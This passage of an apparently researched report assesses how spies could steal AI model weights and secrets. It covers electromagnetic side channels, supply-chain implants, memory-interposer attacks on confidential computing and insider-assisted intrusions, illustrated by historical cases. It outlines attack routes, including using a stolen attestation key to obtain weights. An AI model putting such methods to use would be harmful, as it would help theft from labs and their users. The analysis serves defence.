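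NSA's *TEMPEST* gives the range of leaked signals as half a mile or more through the air in some cases, and perhaps a mile or more along a conductor. *The Discovery of TEMPEST* (Schneier, 2009) identifies the NSA document as a 1972 article by Jeffrey Friedman in an internal agency journal. The agency released parts of it in 2007, according to Crypto Museum.

Bell Telephone discovered by accident during the Second World War that encryption equipment can leak signals. A researcher testing a device that Bell had sold to the US military noticed a spike on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory each time the machine advanced a step, and found that he could read the message from the spikes. The Army's Signal Corps doubted that this would work outside a laboratory, so Bell put engineers in a building in New York about 80 feet from one of the Army's cipher centres. They recorded signals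 for about an hour, and three or four hours later they had recovered about 75% of the text.

Bell suggested shielding the machines, filtering their cables, and masking the signals with other signals. The Army rejected Bell's shielded version because it trapped heat and was hard to maintain, and instead told commanders to control an area about 100 feet across. In 1951 the CIA rediscovered the problem when it read messages a quarter of a mile down a signal line. A new policy then required intelligence sites to control 200 feet in every direction, run at least ten teletypewriters at once, or get a waiver. Officials thought most sites could guard no more than 200 feet, and they had no evidence that interception was impossible from farther away.

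Friedman also describes signs that other countries were collecting emanations. In 1962 an American officer in Japan found an antenna hidden at a government-controlled hospital about a hundred feet from his cipher centre, and by the next day it had disappeared. Two years later, the Americans found a metal grid buried in the ceiling above a communications area at their Moscow embassy, along with more than 40 microphones. These finds justify suspicion, but the released text does not show that anyone used the antenna or the grid to read a message.

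The public learned of the risk in 1985 from Wim van Eck, an engineer at the Dutch telecommunications company PTT. His paper *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* explains that the signal driving a screen of that period resembled a television broadcast. An ordinary television could therefore display a copy of the screen, with about $15 of extra parts to steady the picture. Van Eck got a clear image at about 50 metres from a screen in a plastic case and at about 10 metres from one in a metal case. He estimated a range of about 1 kilometre for plastic cases. He also demonstrated the method with the BBC in London, from a van with a ten-metre mast, and none of the many people who watched asked what the team was doing.

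Van Eck found that other terminals in the same room did not mask a terminal's signal, because even two units of the same model radiated most strongly at different frequencies. This casts some doubt on the assumption behind the ten-teletypewriter rule that machines running together would mask each other, though teletypewriters may have behaved differently from screens.

Spies may have had little practical success with signals leaked by equipment, or they may have kept their successes secret. *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays*, a 2006 Cambridge paper, reported few known published cases in which an attacker had gained anything useful this way. One was from the First World War, when armies listened to enemy field telephones whose current returned through the ground.

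### What laboratories have recovered from AI hardware

Researchers have found similar leaks in chips that run AI models. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) and *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) describe attempts to recover model weights. In the TPUXtract project, which Gizmodo covered in *How to Steal an AI Model Without Actually Hacking Anything*, Ashley Kurian and colleagues tried to recover a model's structure, such as the number and type of its layers. *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to recover a model's structure from farther away.

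Other studies, including *Energon* (2025) and Gargiulo and Kulp's *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), tried to identify what a chip was doing. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026), Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues tried to read the words a language model was generating.

| Study | Device | Where they measured | What they recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
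| BarraCUDA | Nvidia Jetson Nano, a small embedded computer | Beside the chip, with the heatsink removed | 9,564 weights and biases from two layers |
| Kraken, close up | Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano | Above the exposed chip | All 288 weights in one layer of a tiny network |
| Kraken, at a distance | Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card | 1 metre away, through glass | Strong clues to three individual weights |
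| TPUXtract | Google Edge TPU, a small AI chip | With a sensor at the chip | The model's structure |
| Xiao and colleagues | Five consumer graphics cards | Up to 6 metres away, and through walls | The model's structure |
| Alhalawani and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist computer | On the underside of the circuit board | Generated words and the gist of prompts |
| Energon | Nvidia A40, a data-centre chip | From its power readings | Which of several known models was running |
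| Gargiulo and Kulp | Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip | Around its power cables | Whether it was training a model, running one or doing other work |

BarraCUDA shows how weights can leak. A neural network multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds the results to a running total. Each time the total changes, some of the bits that store it flip, and the number of flips affects the chip's emissions. An attacker who knows the inputs can guess a weight, calculate how many bits would flip for each input, and compare those predictions with recordings of the emissions. The right guess should match the recordings best. Horvath and colleagues had to choose among about 35,000 possible values for each 16-bit weight.

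The researchers needed ten days to make the recordings and another day or two to align them, after which they could extract a weight every six minutes. They also had to know the model's architecture and practise on an identical device. They did not recover all of the model's millions of weights because they lacked the computing power, but they thought a well-funded company or state could do so.

At six minutes per weight, recovering a frontier model with a trillion weights would take about 11 million years on one computer, or about 11 years on a million. Better methods may reduce that considerably. In Kraken, Horvath and colleagues typically needed between 100,000 and 300,000 recordings to recover a weight, compared with millions in BarraCUDA. They also attacked the specialised circuits that large models use, but they still describe the computing power needed to recover every layer as a major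 obstacle.

Their test at one metre was much easier than stealing a model. They assumed they already knew seven neighbouring weights and tried to find the eighth among 5,106 possible values. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for a third. They say exploiting the leak at this distance "is not yet practical". An attacker would have to recover fewer weights if the developer had only fine-tuned a public model by adding a small set of new ones, but frontier labs train their own models from scratch.

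A model's structure is easier to recover because it affects the timing of whole stages of work. TPUXtract compared a chip's electromagnetic signature with signatures recorded from other models. Xiao and colleagues trained a system on many random networks, and it identified the layers with 97.6% accuracy and their settings with 94.0%. They imagine someone posing as maintenance staff and walking past an AI company's office with a receiver in a backpack. This result is the most worrying for an office where researchers test unreleased designs on their own workstations. The attack would reveal an algorithmic insight, but not how the company trained the model or what data it used.

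The leak of generated words threatens users more than developers. Alhalawani and colleagues could tell 50 medical and private words apart with 97.2% accuracy. For words their system had not seen before, the correct word was among its top 100 guesses, out of about 128,000 possibilities, in 67% of cases. They made the word come second in every reply and kept the processor's speed constant, so ordinary conversations would be harder to read.

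### From the bench to the server hall

Most of these devices are far smaller than the ones that run frontier models. According to *GPTPU* (2021), an Edge TPU had 8 megabytes of memory and used 2 watts, while Google's data-centre version could draw up to 250 watts. Horvath and colleagues had to monitor processing blocks, of which the Jetson Nano has one and the Orin Nano has eight. They suggest that an attacker could use several probes on a large data-centre chip, at greater cost. A frontier model also runs across many such chips, so an attacker would have to collect signals from all of them and work out which part of the model each one held.

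An intruder would also struggle to take the measurements unnoticed. Removing the heatsink from a powerful chip could make it overheat and shut down, alerting its operators. Racks and server cases are metal, and Horvath and colleagues say metal shielding would stop the leak from being picked up at a distance. Their method also requires knowing the inputs. A lab's customer can choose what to ask a model, but would not normally know which machine answered or whose questions it was handling at the same time.

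The two studies of data-centre chips show that this class of hardware still leaks some information. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around the power cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of AI models and other programs. They could tell training, running a model and other work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models their system had not been trained on. They then tried four ways of disguising training as ordinary use, which reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. Their system still usually detected the training, though less reliably when it had not been trained on the disguise and the disguise updated only a small set of added weights.

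The method is proposed as a way for inspectors to check compliance with AI agreements without relying on the operator's own reports. A spy could use the same signal to learn when a lab had started training. However, both inspectors and spies would need access to the power cables, and a spy would learn little from one chip among thousands. *Energon* suggests that power readings can also distinguish one known model from another, but this is less useful to someone studying a model that nobody outside the lab has seen.

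None of these experiments took weights from a data-centre chip. Anyone who could open a lab's servers for ten days would probably have quicker ways to steal a model, such as copying the drive that stores it.

### How much data each channel can carry

*Soft Tempest* describes malicious software that could search an offline computer for encryption keys and make the monitor's circuits broadcast them to a nearby receiver. The transmission speed determines which assets could be stolen this way.

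The table compares three speeds. The slowest, 1,000 bits a second, is what a hidden radio link might manage. The middle speed comes from *NVBleed*, in which Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) secretly sent more than 70,000 bits a second between two connected graphics chips, with about 5% errors. They used software rather than emanations, and the data stayed inside the computer, so a thief would need another way to get it out. The fastest, one gigabit a second, is the speed of an ordinary wired office connection.

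| Stolen data | Bits | At 1,000 bits a second | At 70,000 bits a second | At one gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 256-bit encryption key | 256 | About a quarter of a second | Under a hundredth of a second | Under a millionth of a second |
| 1 megabyte of code | 8 million | 2.2 hours | 2 minutes | Under a hundredth of a second |
| 10 megabytes of meeting transcripts | 80 million | 22 hours | 19 minutes | Under a tenth of a second |
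| One trillion weights at one byte each | 8 trillion | 254 years | 3.6 years | 2.2 hours |

Slow radio channels are suited to stealing credentials and short messages. They could also carry a training method, if an implant could find the right few pages on the machine. Emanations from a screen could reveal plans, because van Eck's method copied whatever the user was reading. Emanations from a chip are better suited to revealing a model's structure or activity. Stealing the full weights requires a fast network connection or someone who can carry a storage device out.

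A tampered server on a lab's network might already have a fast connection, but sending several terabytes over it could show up in the lab's traffic records. A radio signal might pass unnoticed. Although the radio channel is slow, the intruder could use it to steal a key, then use the key to get the weights by another route.

### Equipment altered before it arrives

A state can alter equipment on its way to the buyer, without anyone entering the buyer's building. In December 2013 Der Spiegel reported, from leaked documents, that the NSA intercepted deliveries of computer equipment. An internal NSA document from 2010, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, describes how staff diverted servers and routers being shipped to a target, took them to a secret location, added implants, then repackaged them and sent them on. A photograph with the document shows people opening a box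 with the logo of Cisco, the American network equipment maker.

The document is strong evidence because it comes from the agency that carried out the operation. It describes one implant that contacted the NSA after several months and gave it access to the network where the equipment had been installed. A lab that inspected its equipment only on delivery could miss a similar implant if the parcel looked normal and the device sent nothing for months.

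Interception needs less inside help than placing an agent, but the service must learn what the target has ordered and reach the parcel. AI labs buy equipment in large quantities, which gives a service more parcels to choose from but makes it harder to ensure that an altered machine ends up somewhere useful. A router or a server that manages other machines would probably be a better target than one chip among thousands.

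The best-known claim of tampering at a factory remains unproven. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to circuit boards made for Supermicro, an American server company, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon all denied the report. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials by Apple and Amazon. Supermicro later announced that an outside investigation had found no malicious hardware on its boards.

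Bloomberg stood by its reporting, which relied largely on unnamed sources, and published further allegations in 2021. But nobody has publicly produced an altered board, although the original report implied that there were many. The leaked NSA documents show that hardware tampering is practical, but they don't confirm this story. Implants added at the factory would reach more customers than implants added to intercepted parcels, but each additional altered board would give someone another chance to find one.

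### Reading protected memory

Confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the people who run the computer. The processor encrypts what it stores in memory and keeps the key inside itself. It can also send a remote customer a signed statement that it is a genuine chip running the expected software, a process called attestation. RAND's 2024 report recommended confidential computing for protecting model weights while a lab is using them, when ordinary encryption of stored files no longer helps.

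Three research projects defeated these protections in 2025 with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a computer's processor and its memory. Battering RAM, led by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium, broke protections from Intel and AMD with an interposer that cost about $50. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used one built for less than $1,000 and recovered the secret key that an Intel processor uses to sign its attestations.

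Battering RAM and WireTap worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail, which shares some researchers with WireTap, extended the attack to DDR5, which newer servers use, again for less than $1,000. It extracted attestation keys from machines using Intel's and AMD's more recent protections. It also showed that someone with a stolen key could undermine Nvidia's confidential computing for AI chips, because that system relies on the main processor being trustworthy.

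These attacks work because chip designers, to gain speed, made the processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way every time. An observer can therefore see when a value repeats and, with enough comparisons, work out some of what it is. The equipment is cheap, but the attacker also needs to open the server and fit the board, and generally needs a high level of control over the machine's software. A burglar with a few minutes in the building is unlikely to have both the time with the hardware and the control over the software, but a dishonest data-centre operator would, and a technician or a state that could give orders to either might.

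A spy could use a stolen attestation key, though it is only a small piece of data, to obtain a lab's model weights. A lab might send its encrypted weights to a rented machine and release the decryption key only after the machine passed attestation. Someone with the stolen attestation key could make an unprotected machine appear to pass, and the lab would then send it the weights over a fast connection and release the decryption key. The researchers demonstrated their attacks on their own equipment, and there is no public case of anyone stealing a lab's weights this way.

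Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind fall outside their threat model, the list of attacks a product is designed to resist. Nvidia responded similarly to BarraCUDA. According to Horvath and colleagues, the company acknowledged their findings and recommended that users follow guidelines to prevent physical access. The manufacturers have a reasonable point, because it is difficult to protect a chip from someone who can attach equipment to it, and stronger memory encryption would probably make the chip slower or more expensive.

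But customers often buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust whoever runs the building. The exclusion may matter little for a lab that owns a guarded data centre, since it can restrict and record who opens its servers. A lab that rents machines abroad has to rely on the host for that, because attestation can confirm that a processor is genuine but not where the machine is or who has opened it.

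## How people on the spot open the way for hackers

Human-enabled hacking is a computer intrusion in which somebody near the target, or employed there, does something the hackers can't do from a distance. That person's task, such as plugging in a drive, may take only a few minutes, and the hackers do the rest. Linwei Ding's thefts from Google don't count, because he had access to the documents and copied them himself.

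A person on the spot can supply what hackers abroad lack. This may be a login they have failed to guess or steal, or a computer inside the network that already runs their code, so that they no longer have to get past the defences facing the internet. If the target keeps its most valuable systems behind an air gap, the person can help get their code across it. The person can also tell them how the systems are arranged and who monitors them.

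### Safran's office in Suzhou

Safran, the French engine maker, had an office in Suzhou, in the Chinese province where Xu Yanjun worked for the MSS. Safran was developing an airliner engine with an American partner while a Chinese state-owned company worked on a comparable one. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Zhang Zhang-Gui* (2018), an indictment of ten people, alleges that provincial MSS officers directed hackers and two of the office's employees. Tian Xi was a product manager, and Gu Gen managed the office's computer infrastructure and security. The indictment does not name Safran, but the Sixth Circuit referred to the hacking of Safran when it ruled on Xu's appeal.

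Tian allegedly got the hackers into the network. In November 2013 an intelligence officer said he would bring Tian "the horse" that night, meaning a Trojan horse, a harmful program disguised as a harmless one. The officer suggested that Tian take the visiting Frenchmen out to dinner and said he would pretend to run into them there. In December the officer asked three times whether Tian had planted the program. On 25 January 2014, Tian allegedly used a USB drive to infect a company laptop and texted that he had done it. The laptop then began contacting an internet address that the hackers controlled.

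Gu supplied information from inside the company. Eight days before the infection, he told the same officer that the company was warning staff about a fake email. The officer checked with Chai Meng, an MSS colleague who dealt with the hackers, and told Gu that Chai's group had sent it. In February, one of the company's computers contacted another of the hackers' addresses, and American officials alerted the French authorities. A week later, the officer wrote to Chai that the French had asked Gu to look into that address. Within hours, one of the conspirators had deleted it. A hacker in Nanjing could not easily have learned which address the investigators had found, but Gu knew because Safran had asked him about it.

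Most of this remains an accusation. Space War reported after Xu's conviction in 2021 that none of the ten had been arrested, and that China had accused the United States of "making something out of thin air". But the Justice Department says evidence at Xu's trial showed that he had directed the planting of the malware, ordered its destruction and monitored the cover-up. The verdict alone doesn't prove those claims, or that computers were copied in hotel rooms.

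The aim was to get from the laptop into Safran's network in France, but the indictment lists no files that the hackers took this way. In September 2014 they allegedly used one of Safran's web domains to infect a supplier in Oregon and stole its data until the following May. Prosecutors did not say whether the laptop had helped the hackers do this.

The indictment also describes intrusions the group carried out without insiders. It names or describes 13 targeted companies and details five intrusions, of which only Safran's involved help from employees. At an Arizona company that made parts for the same engine, the hackers got in with an email containing a malicious link, then kept returning to one of its servers for about 11 months.

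Safran's office was in the MSS's own province, where an officer could meet employees at a restaurant with little fear of arrest. Safran may also have been harder to break into than the others, but the approach to Tian overlapped with the fake emails, so the MSS does not seem to have waited for remote methods to fail before it used people.

### The code that reached Natanz

The United States and Israel reportedly created the malicious code Stuxnet to damage the uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. An air gap separated the computers that controlled the centrifuges from the internet. *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* (Zetter and Modderkolk, 2019) cites intelligence sources who said that the CIA and Mossad asked the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, for help in 2004. In January 2024, Modderkolk published a different account in the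 Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant*.

| | 2019 account | 2024 account |
|---|---|---|
| Who took the code in | An unnamed Iranian engineer | Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer who worked in Dubai |
| When the AIVD recruited him | By 2004 | 2005 |
| His reason to be there | He posed as a mechanic for a front company | He installed equipment at the plant |
| How the code got in | On a USB drive, or through another engineer's infected computer | Probably in a water pump |

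In the 2019 account, the engineer gave the hackers information first and access later. NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019) reports that the Iranians distrusted one company set up for the operation, but that a second, which installed peripheral equipment, got him into the plant several times. He collected information about the control computers, which the Americans and Israelis used to adapt their code. Around September 2007, he took in a USB drive carrying the code. SC Media's *Dutch agency recruited Iranian mole to help U.S. and Israel plant Stuxnet* gives the alternative, in which he infected the system of one of the plant's engineers.

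Van Sabben suited the job for other reasons. According to NL Times, he had a technical background, already did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife with family there. Cyber Daily reports that he and the AIVD knew the operation would delay Iran's nuclear programme but did not know what code he was carrying. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation* describes the later public debate over how much the Dutch services knew.

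The Dutch technology publication Computable treats the new account as a correction of the old one. That seems reasonable, because Modderkolk worked on both and the second names someone whose life and travels others can check. But both accounts rely on anonymous intelligence sources, and the pump is the second account's weaker part. An ordinary pump has nowhere to store a program, so the code would have had to be in an electronic controller supplied with it or on a computer used to install it. One man may also have gathered the information and another delivered the code.

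The accounts agree that a recruited engineer with a plausible reason to visit got the code into the plant. One of de Volkskrant's sources called the Dutch route the most important way in, so there may have been others.

Sometimes the person who carries code across an air gap is not an agent. In an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who directs a research centre at RAND, said that hackers leave USB sticks in car parks because somebody will plug one in. He said this had happened at several American nuclear sites. He also described a $180 charging cable with a hidden device that lets an attacker control the computer remotely, though he knew of no reported case of its use. These methods don't require recruiting anyone, but the attacker can't choose which computer the finder will use, whereas an engineer at Natanz could have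 gone to the right one.

### From Rio to The Hague

Officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, have travelled to get access for hackers at home. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Aleksei Sergeyevich Morenets* (2018), an indictment of seven officers, describes how hackers in Russia usually began with fake emails designed to steal passwords. If those failed, or the stolen accounts lacked enough access, a team travelled to the target, broke into the Wi-Fi its staff were using and passed the access back to Russia.

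In 2016 the team targeted anti-doping organizations, whose findings had led to bans on Russian athletes at that summer's Olympics in Rio de Janeiro. Two officers, Aleksei Morenets and Evgenii Serebriakov, were in Rio from 13 to 19 August, while a colleague researched the Wi-Fi routers at a hotel chain where Olympic officials were staying. On the day the two men left, the conspirators captured an Olympic official's login for the World Anti-Doping Agency's database of drug tests and medical records. They used it to open records available to that official but did not get into the wider database.

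In September the same two officers went to Lausanne, Switzerland, where a senior Canadian anti-doping official was attending a conference. Serebriakov stayed at the official's hotel. The day after the officers arrived, they and their colleagues allegedly broke into the hotel's Wi-Fi and used it to reach the official's laptop. By the following day the hackers had begun to move from the laptop into the Canadian organization's network. The official noticed a strange message in the "sent" folder that day, but the hackers kept their access for more than a month, until the organization took its network offline.

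The indictment presents these trips as a fallback, but its dates suggest that some were planned early. Morenets first went to Rio on 10 July 2016, and prosecutors mention no scan of an anti-doping agency's network until eight days later. They may have left out earlier remote attempts. The GRU may also have sent him ahead because the Olympics would bring many of its targets to a few hotels in one city.

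The team was caught in The Hague in April 2018. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) was investigating chemical attacks in Syria and the poisoning of a former GRU officer in England. Four officers with diplomatic passports checked into a hotel next to its headquarters and hired a car. Dark Reading's *US Indicts 7 Russian Intel Officers for Hacking Anti-Doping Organizations* reports that they parked it at the Marriott with its boot facing the OPCW's building. The car contained equipment that could intercept Wi-Fi signals and collect users' passwords, and a jacket covered the antenna.

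Dutch military intelligence stopped the operation on 13 April, soon after the officers switched on the equipment. The equipment they left behind held evidence of two earlier operations: a record of connections to the two hotels in Lausanne and a photograph that placed Serebriakov in Rio. The officers also had tickets for a 17 April train to Switzerland, where prosecutors say they planned to target a laboratory that did chemical analysis for the OPCW.

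The Netherlands immediately expelled all four, according to PBS, so no court has tested the evidence against them. CyberScoop's *Justice Department charges 7 Russian intelligence officers* reports that Russia's foreign ministry denied similar British accusations the same week. Even so, the seized equipment makes this one of the best-documented cases of its kind.

### The offer at Tesla

A 2020 criminal case gives some idea of how much an insider's access to a company's network is worth. Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian citizen, offered an employee at Tesla's Nevada factory $1 million to install malware. He and his associates planned to steal company data and demand a ransom for it. The employee reported the offer to Tesla, which called the FBI. Kriuchkov pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to the roughly ten months he had already spent in custody. Prosecutors did not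 accuse him of working for a state.

The offer shows what the gang said it would pay, but not what the employee would have accepted or whether the gang would have paid. On RAND's scale of attackers, $1 million is the entire budget of a crime syndicate's OC3 operation but a tenth of the budget for a standard OC4 state operation. A ransom gang also has to pay its insider out of any ransom the victim pays, a limit that a state seeking a frontier model would not have.

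The more useful detail may be that the employee reported it. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that if a lab gave 50 people full access to its weights, and was 98% confident in each of them, there would still be almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. The calculation assumes that each person's honesty is independent of the others', and the 98% is illustrative. A recruiter would still have to find someone willing, though, and on the same assumption he would have only a 2% chance if he approached one of the 50 at random. If that person went to the FBI, he would not get to ask the other 49.

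### A neighbour's Wi-Fi

A case that the security company Volexity described in November 2024 shows that hackers may need only a nearby computer, rather than a nearby person, to get into a target whose internet-facing systems are well protected. The target was an unnamed organization in Washington, and the hackers wanted information about Ukraine, according to TechTarget's *Volexity details Russia's novel 'Nearest Neighbor Attack'*. MITRE ATT&CK's *APT28 Nearest Neighbor Campaign* (2025) dates the start of the campaign to February 2022 and attributes it to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments link to the GRU.

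The hackers found three employees' passwords by trying likely ones on the organization's public services. The passwords were not enough to log in to these services, which also required a second proof of identity. The organization's Wi-Fi network required only a password, but the hackers were thousands of miles away.

Help Net Security's *Faraway Russian hackers breached US organization via Wi-Fi* (2024) describes how the hackers reached their target through its neighbours. They broke into a nearby organization and looked for computers that were connected to its network by cable but also had Wi-Fi adapters. They used one of these adapters and a stolen password to join the target's Wi-Fi. They had got into the neighbour partly with stolen credentials for remote access that required no second proof of identity, and partly over Wi-Fi from a third organization nearby. After the target threw them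 out, they came back through its guest Wi-Fi, which was not completely separate from its main network.

The Hague team had also wanted to get onto a target's Wi-Fi, and TechSpot describes the newer method as an evolution of what the GRU tried there. SecurityWeek reports that Volexity considered it equivalent to a close-access operation, except that the hackers no longer risked being identified or detained. They also didn't have to rent a car or risk leaving behind equipment that held evidence of earlier trips.

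The case shows that hackers can break into a target with strong defences against the internet without human help. But this target had left its Wi-Fi much less protected than its public services. If the Wi-Fi had required a second proof of identity, the neighbour's computer would have been much less useful to the hackers. The method would not have worked at all on a network with no wireless connection, and the network at Natanz was supposed to have none.

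It also had drawbacks that a good insider might have helped the hackers avoid. They had to break into at least two other organizations, any of which could have noticed. They had no one like Gu to tell them what the target's investigators had found. That information might have let them avoid being thrown out.

### When a person adds most

People on the spot help hackers most when every remote route is closed, and an air gap closes more routes than any password system can. Even then, hackers may be able to rely on an employee who unknowingly carries in an infected device. They most need a recruit when the code has to reach one particular machine. Strong sign-in rules also make insiders more valuable, because an employee who has already signed in can run a program that a thief with only a stolen password could not. Better network security should therefore make an AI lab's staff, and its neighbours'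 computers, more attractive targets.

Human help is fast only if the person is already in place or the target is travelling. In Lausanne, the GRU reached a network in Canada about two days after checking in. By contrast, Tian planted a program two months after the officer first offered to bring it, and the delivery at Natanz came about three years after the CIA and Mossad asked for Dutch help. A state with no one near a lab when it decides to steal something would often do better to start with remote hacking and recruit at the same time.

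A person on the spot can also tell the hackers whether an intrusion worked and whether the target has noticed. Tian could confirm that he had infected the laptop, and Gu could report what the company knew about it. A remote hacker who sees no reaction can't tell whether the target has missed the intrusion or is quietly watching it. This matters most in a long theft, such as copying terabytes of model weights, because the hackers need to know when to slow down or stop. For such a theft, a source on the lab's security staff might be more useful than a researcher with access to the model.

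People on the spot add least where an ordinary fake email still works, as it did at the Arizona supplier. Sending or recruiting someone there would mainly have added the risk of an arrest.

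## What stolen technology has been worth to the states that stole it

The value of stolen technology to a state depends on four things: whether the thief gets the material, whether it is complete, whether the people who receive it can understand it, and whether they have the means to use it. If any one of these is entirely lacking, the theft is worth nothing. The spies are responsible for the first two, but the other two depend on the state's own scientists, factories and money. Private thieves need resources too. Linwei Ding had 14,000 pages of Google's documents and still needed investors.

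### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet theft of the American atomic bomb came close to meeting all four conditions. Klaus Fuchs was a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. In June 1945, weeks before the Americans tested their plutonium bomb, he gave a Soviet courier a description of it with a sketch and the main dimensions. Theodore Hall, a teenage American physicist there, had volunteered information about the design the previous autumn. Neither man knew the other was spying, so Soviet scientists could check one account against the other.

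The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was close to a copy of an American one. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence. A US congressional committee concluded in 1951 that atomic spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. Both estimates are guesses about what would have happened without the spying, but it is reassuring that they are similar. In 1951 the Soviet Union also tested a bomb of its own design, lighter and more powerful than the copy, so its scientists were evidently close to being able to build one without Fuchs's information.

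The saving was only a year or two because the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and learn to separate the plutonium they made. This took most of the four years between Fuchs's description of the bomb and the test. Igor Kurchatov, who ran the scientific work, reportedly thought that about 100 tonnes of uranium seized in defeated Germany had saved a year by itself. His scientists also had to check the stolen information, since it might have contained mistakes or been planted.

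### Khan's centrifuges

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job in 1972 at an Amsterdam engineering company that was a subcontractor to the Dutch partner in Urenco. Urenco, a European consortium, enriched uranium in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed to separate its lighter atoms. In 1974 Khan spent about two weeks at Urenco's plant in Almelo translating German documents about an advanced centrifuge. He offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister that year. At the end of 1975 he returned to Pakistan with designs for two types of centrifuge and knowledge of which European companies made the parts.

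The list of suppliers may have been worth as much as the drawings. Pakistan could not make many of the components, so it bought them, including thousands of steel rotor tubes from a Dutch company. Khan had also worked with the people who built the machines, and he could explain the drawings to his engineers.

Even so, progress was slow. Khan said Pakistan first enriched a little uranium in 1978, and by most accounts it did not produce weapon-grade material until the early 1980s. The theft probably still saved Pakistan a good deal of time, because it let a country with little relevant industry start from machines that others had already tested.

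Libya later bought centrifuges, parts and bomb-design documents from Khan's network. It had much less scientific and industrial capacity than Pakistan, and it gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003 without having built a working enrichment plant. Buying much of the same technology clearly did not give Libya Pakistan's capability, but weaker capacity may not be the only reason, because Libya also had political reasons for stopping.

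### Measuring what East German spies were worth

Fuchs and Khan are famous because the states they helped got the bomb, so their cases may exaggerate what an ordinary theft is worth. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) uses a much broader record. East Germany's foreign intelligence service, part of the Stasi, kept a database of scientific and technical information from its informants in the West. The database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall and lists 189,725 items from 2,968 informants, with dates and keywords.

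The two economists used the 2,000 most common keywords to match items to 16 industrial sectors. They estimated total factor productivity for each sector in East and West Germany. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, so it roughly measures how well an industry uses them. The economists then examined whether the productivity gap between the two countries narrowed after a sector received more stolen information.

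Their main equation relates the change in a sector's gap over three years to the number of items received in the previous three years, per million euros of the sector's output. It controls for lasting differences between sectors, events that affected all sectors in a given year, patent applications (a stand-in for each country's own research) and the initial size of the gap. Each additional item per million euros was associated with a narrowing of 0.049 on a logarithmic scale. An increase of one standard deviation, or 1.4 items per million euros, was therefore associated with a narrowing of about 7 percentage points.

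This could have been a coincidence if the Stasi had sent its spies to industries that were about to catch up anyway. To check, Glitz and Meyersson made one estimate using only the flow of information predicted from informants already active in 1970, whom the Stasi had placed before its later priorities emerged. They based another on informants who stopped reporting, perhaps often because they had retired or changed jobs. Both estimates were larger than the original. They also found no significant narrowing of the gap between West Germany and any of 18 other developed countries, which did not receive the Stasi's information.

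These checks make a causal effect likely, but its size is less certain. By the 2017 estimate, East German productivity was about 35% of the West German level in 1989 and would have been about 33% without the spying, or about 6% lower. The 2020 version of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, published in the *American Economic Review*, puts the loss without spying at 13.3%. An effect of either size would matter to a national economy, but East Germany remained far less productive than West Germany.

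Most of the benefit came from very few items. The Stasi graded some of its material, and only 2.8% of the graded items were "very valuable". These had by far the largest effect on productivity, while the far more numerous "average" and "valuable" items had no detectable effect. Even items graded as low value seemed to help, though much less, so the grades were an imperfect guide to what a factory could use. If a service cannot tell in advance which documents will matter, it has a reason to steal many of them.

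The receiver's ability to use outside knowledge, which economists call absorptive capacity, also mattered. In the quarter of cases where East Germany was closest to the West German level, an additional item had roughly 12 times the estimated effect it had in the quarter where East Germany was furthest behind. The effect in the furthest-behind quarter was too small to distinguish from zero. This is the best statistical evidence here that a receiver has to understand what it gets.

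### The chip that East Germany copied

The historian Kristie Macrakis takes a much less favourable view of the same spying. In *Seduced by Secrets*, she argues that East Germany made poor use of the technology the Stasi was good at collecting. She blames the weak economy and the Stasi itself, which became absorbed in running agents and hunting for enemy ones. She thinks Japan was far better at turning secrets into products.

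Her main example is computing. East German engineers had some early success taking apart and copying Western machines such as the IBM 360, and by 1973 a state company in Dresden was making 80 to 100 computers a year. In the 1980s the government wanted its own 1-megabit memory chip. In November 1986 the head of Carl Zeiss Jena, an East German optics company, formally asked the Stasi for documents and samples of such a chip. Informants delivered a sample in June 1988 and the production technology that September.

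Zeiss presented its first chips to East Germany's leader that same month, but the country never mass-produced them. Making a few working chips in a laboratory is much easier than making millions at a price anyone will pay, and a sample does not show how to run a factory. Western and Japanese companies were already moving on to the next generation. Zatlin's *Out of Sight* (2008) also finds that stolen samples of Toshiba and Intel chips did not help East Germany narrow the gap. Macrakis called the computing effort a "fiasco" in a *Science* interview excerpted by OODA Loop.

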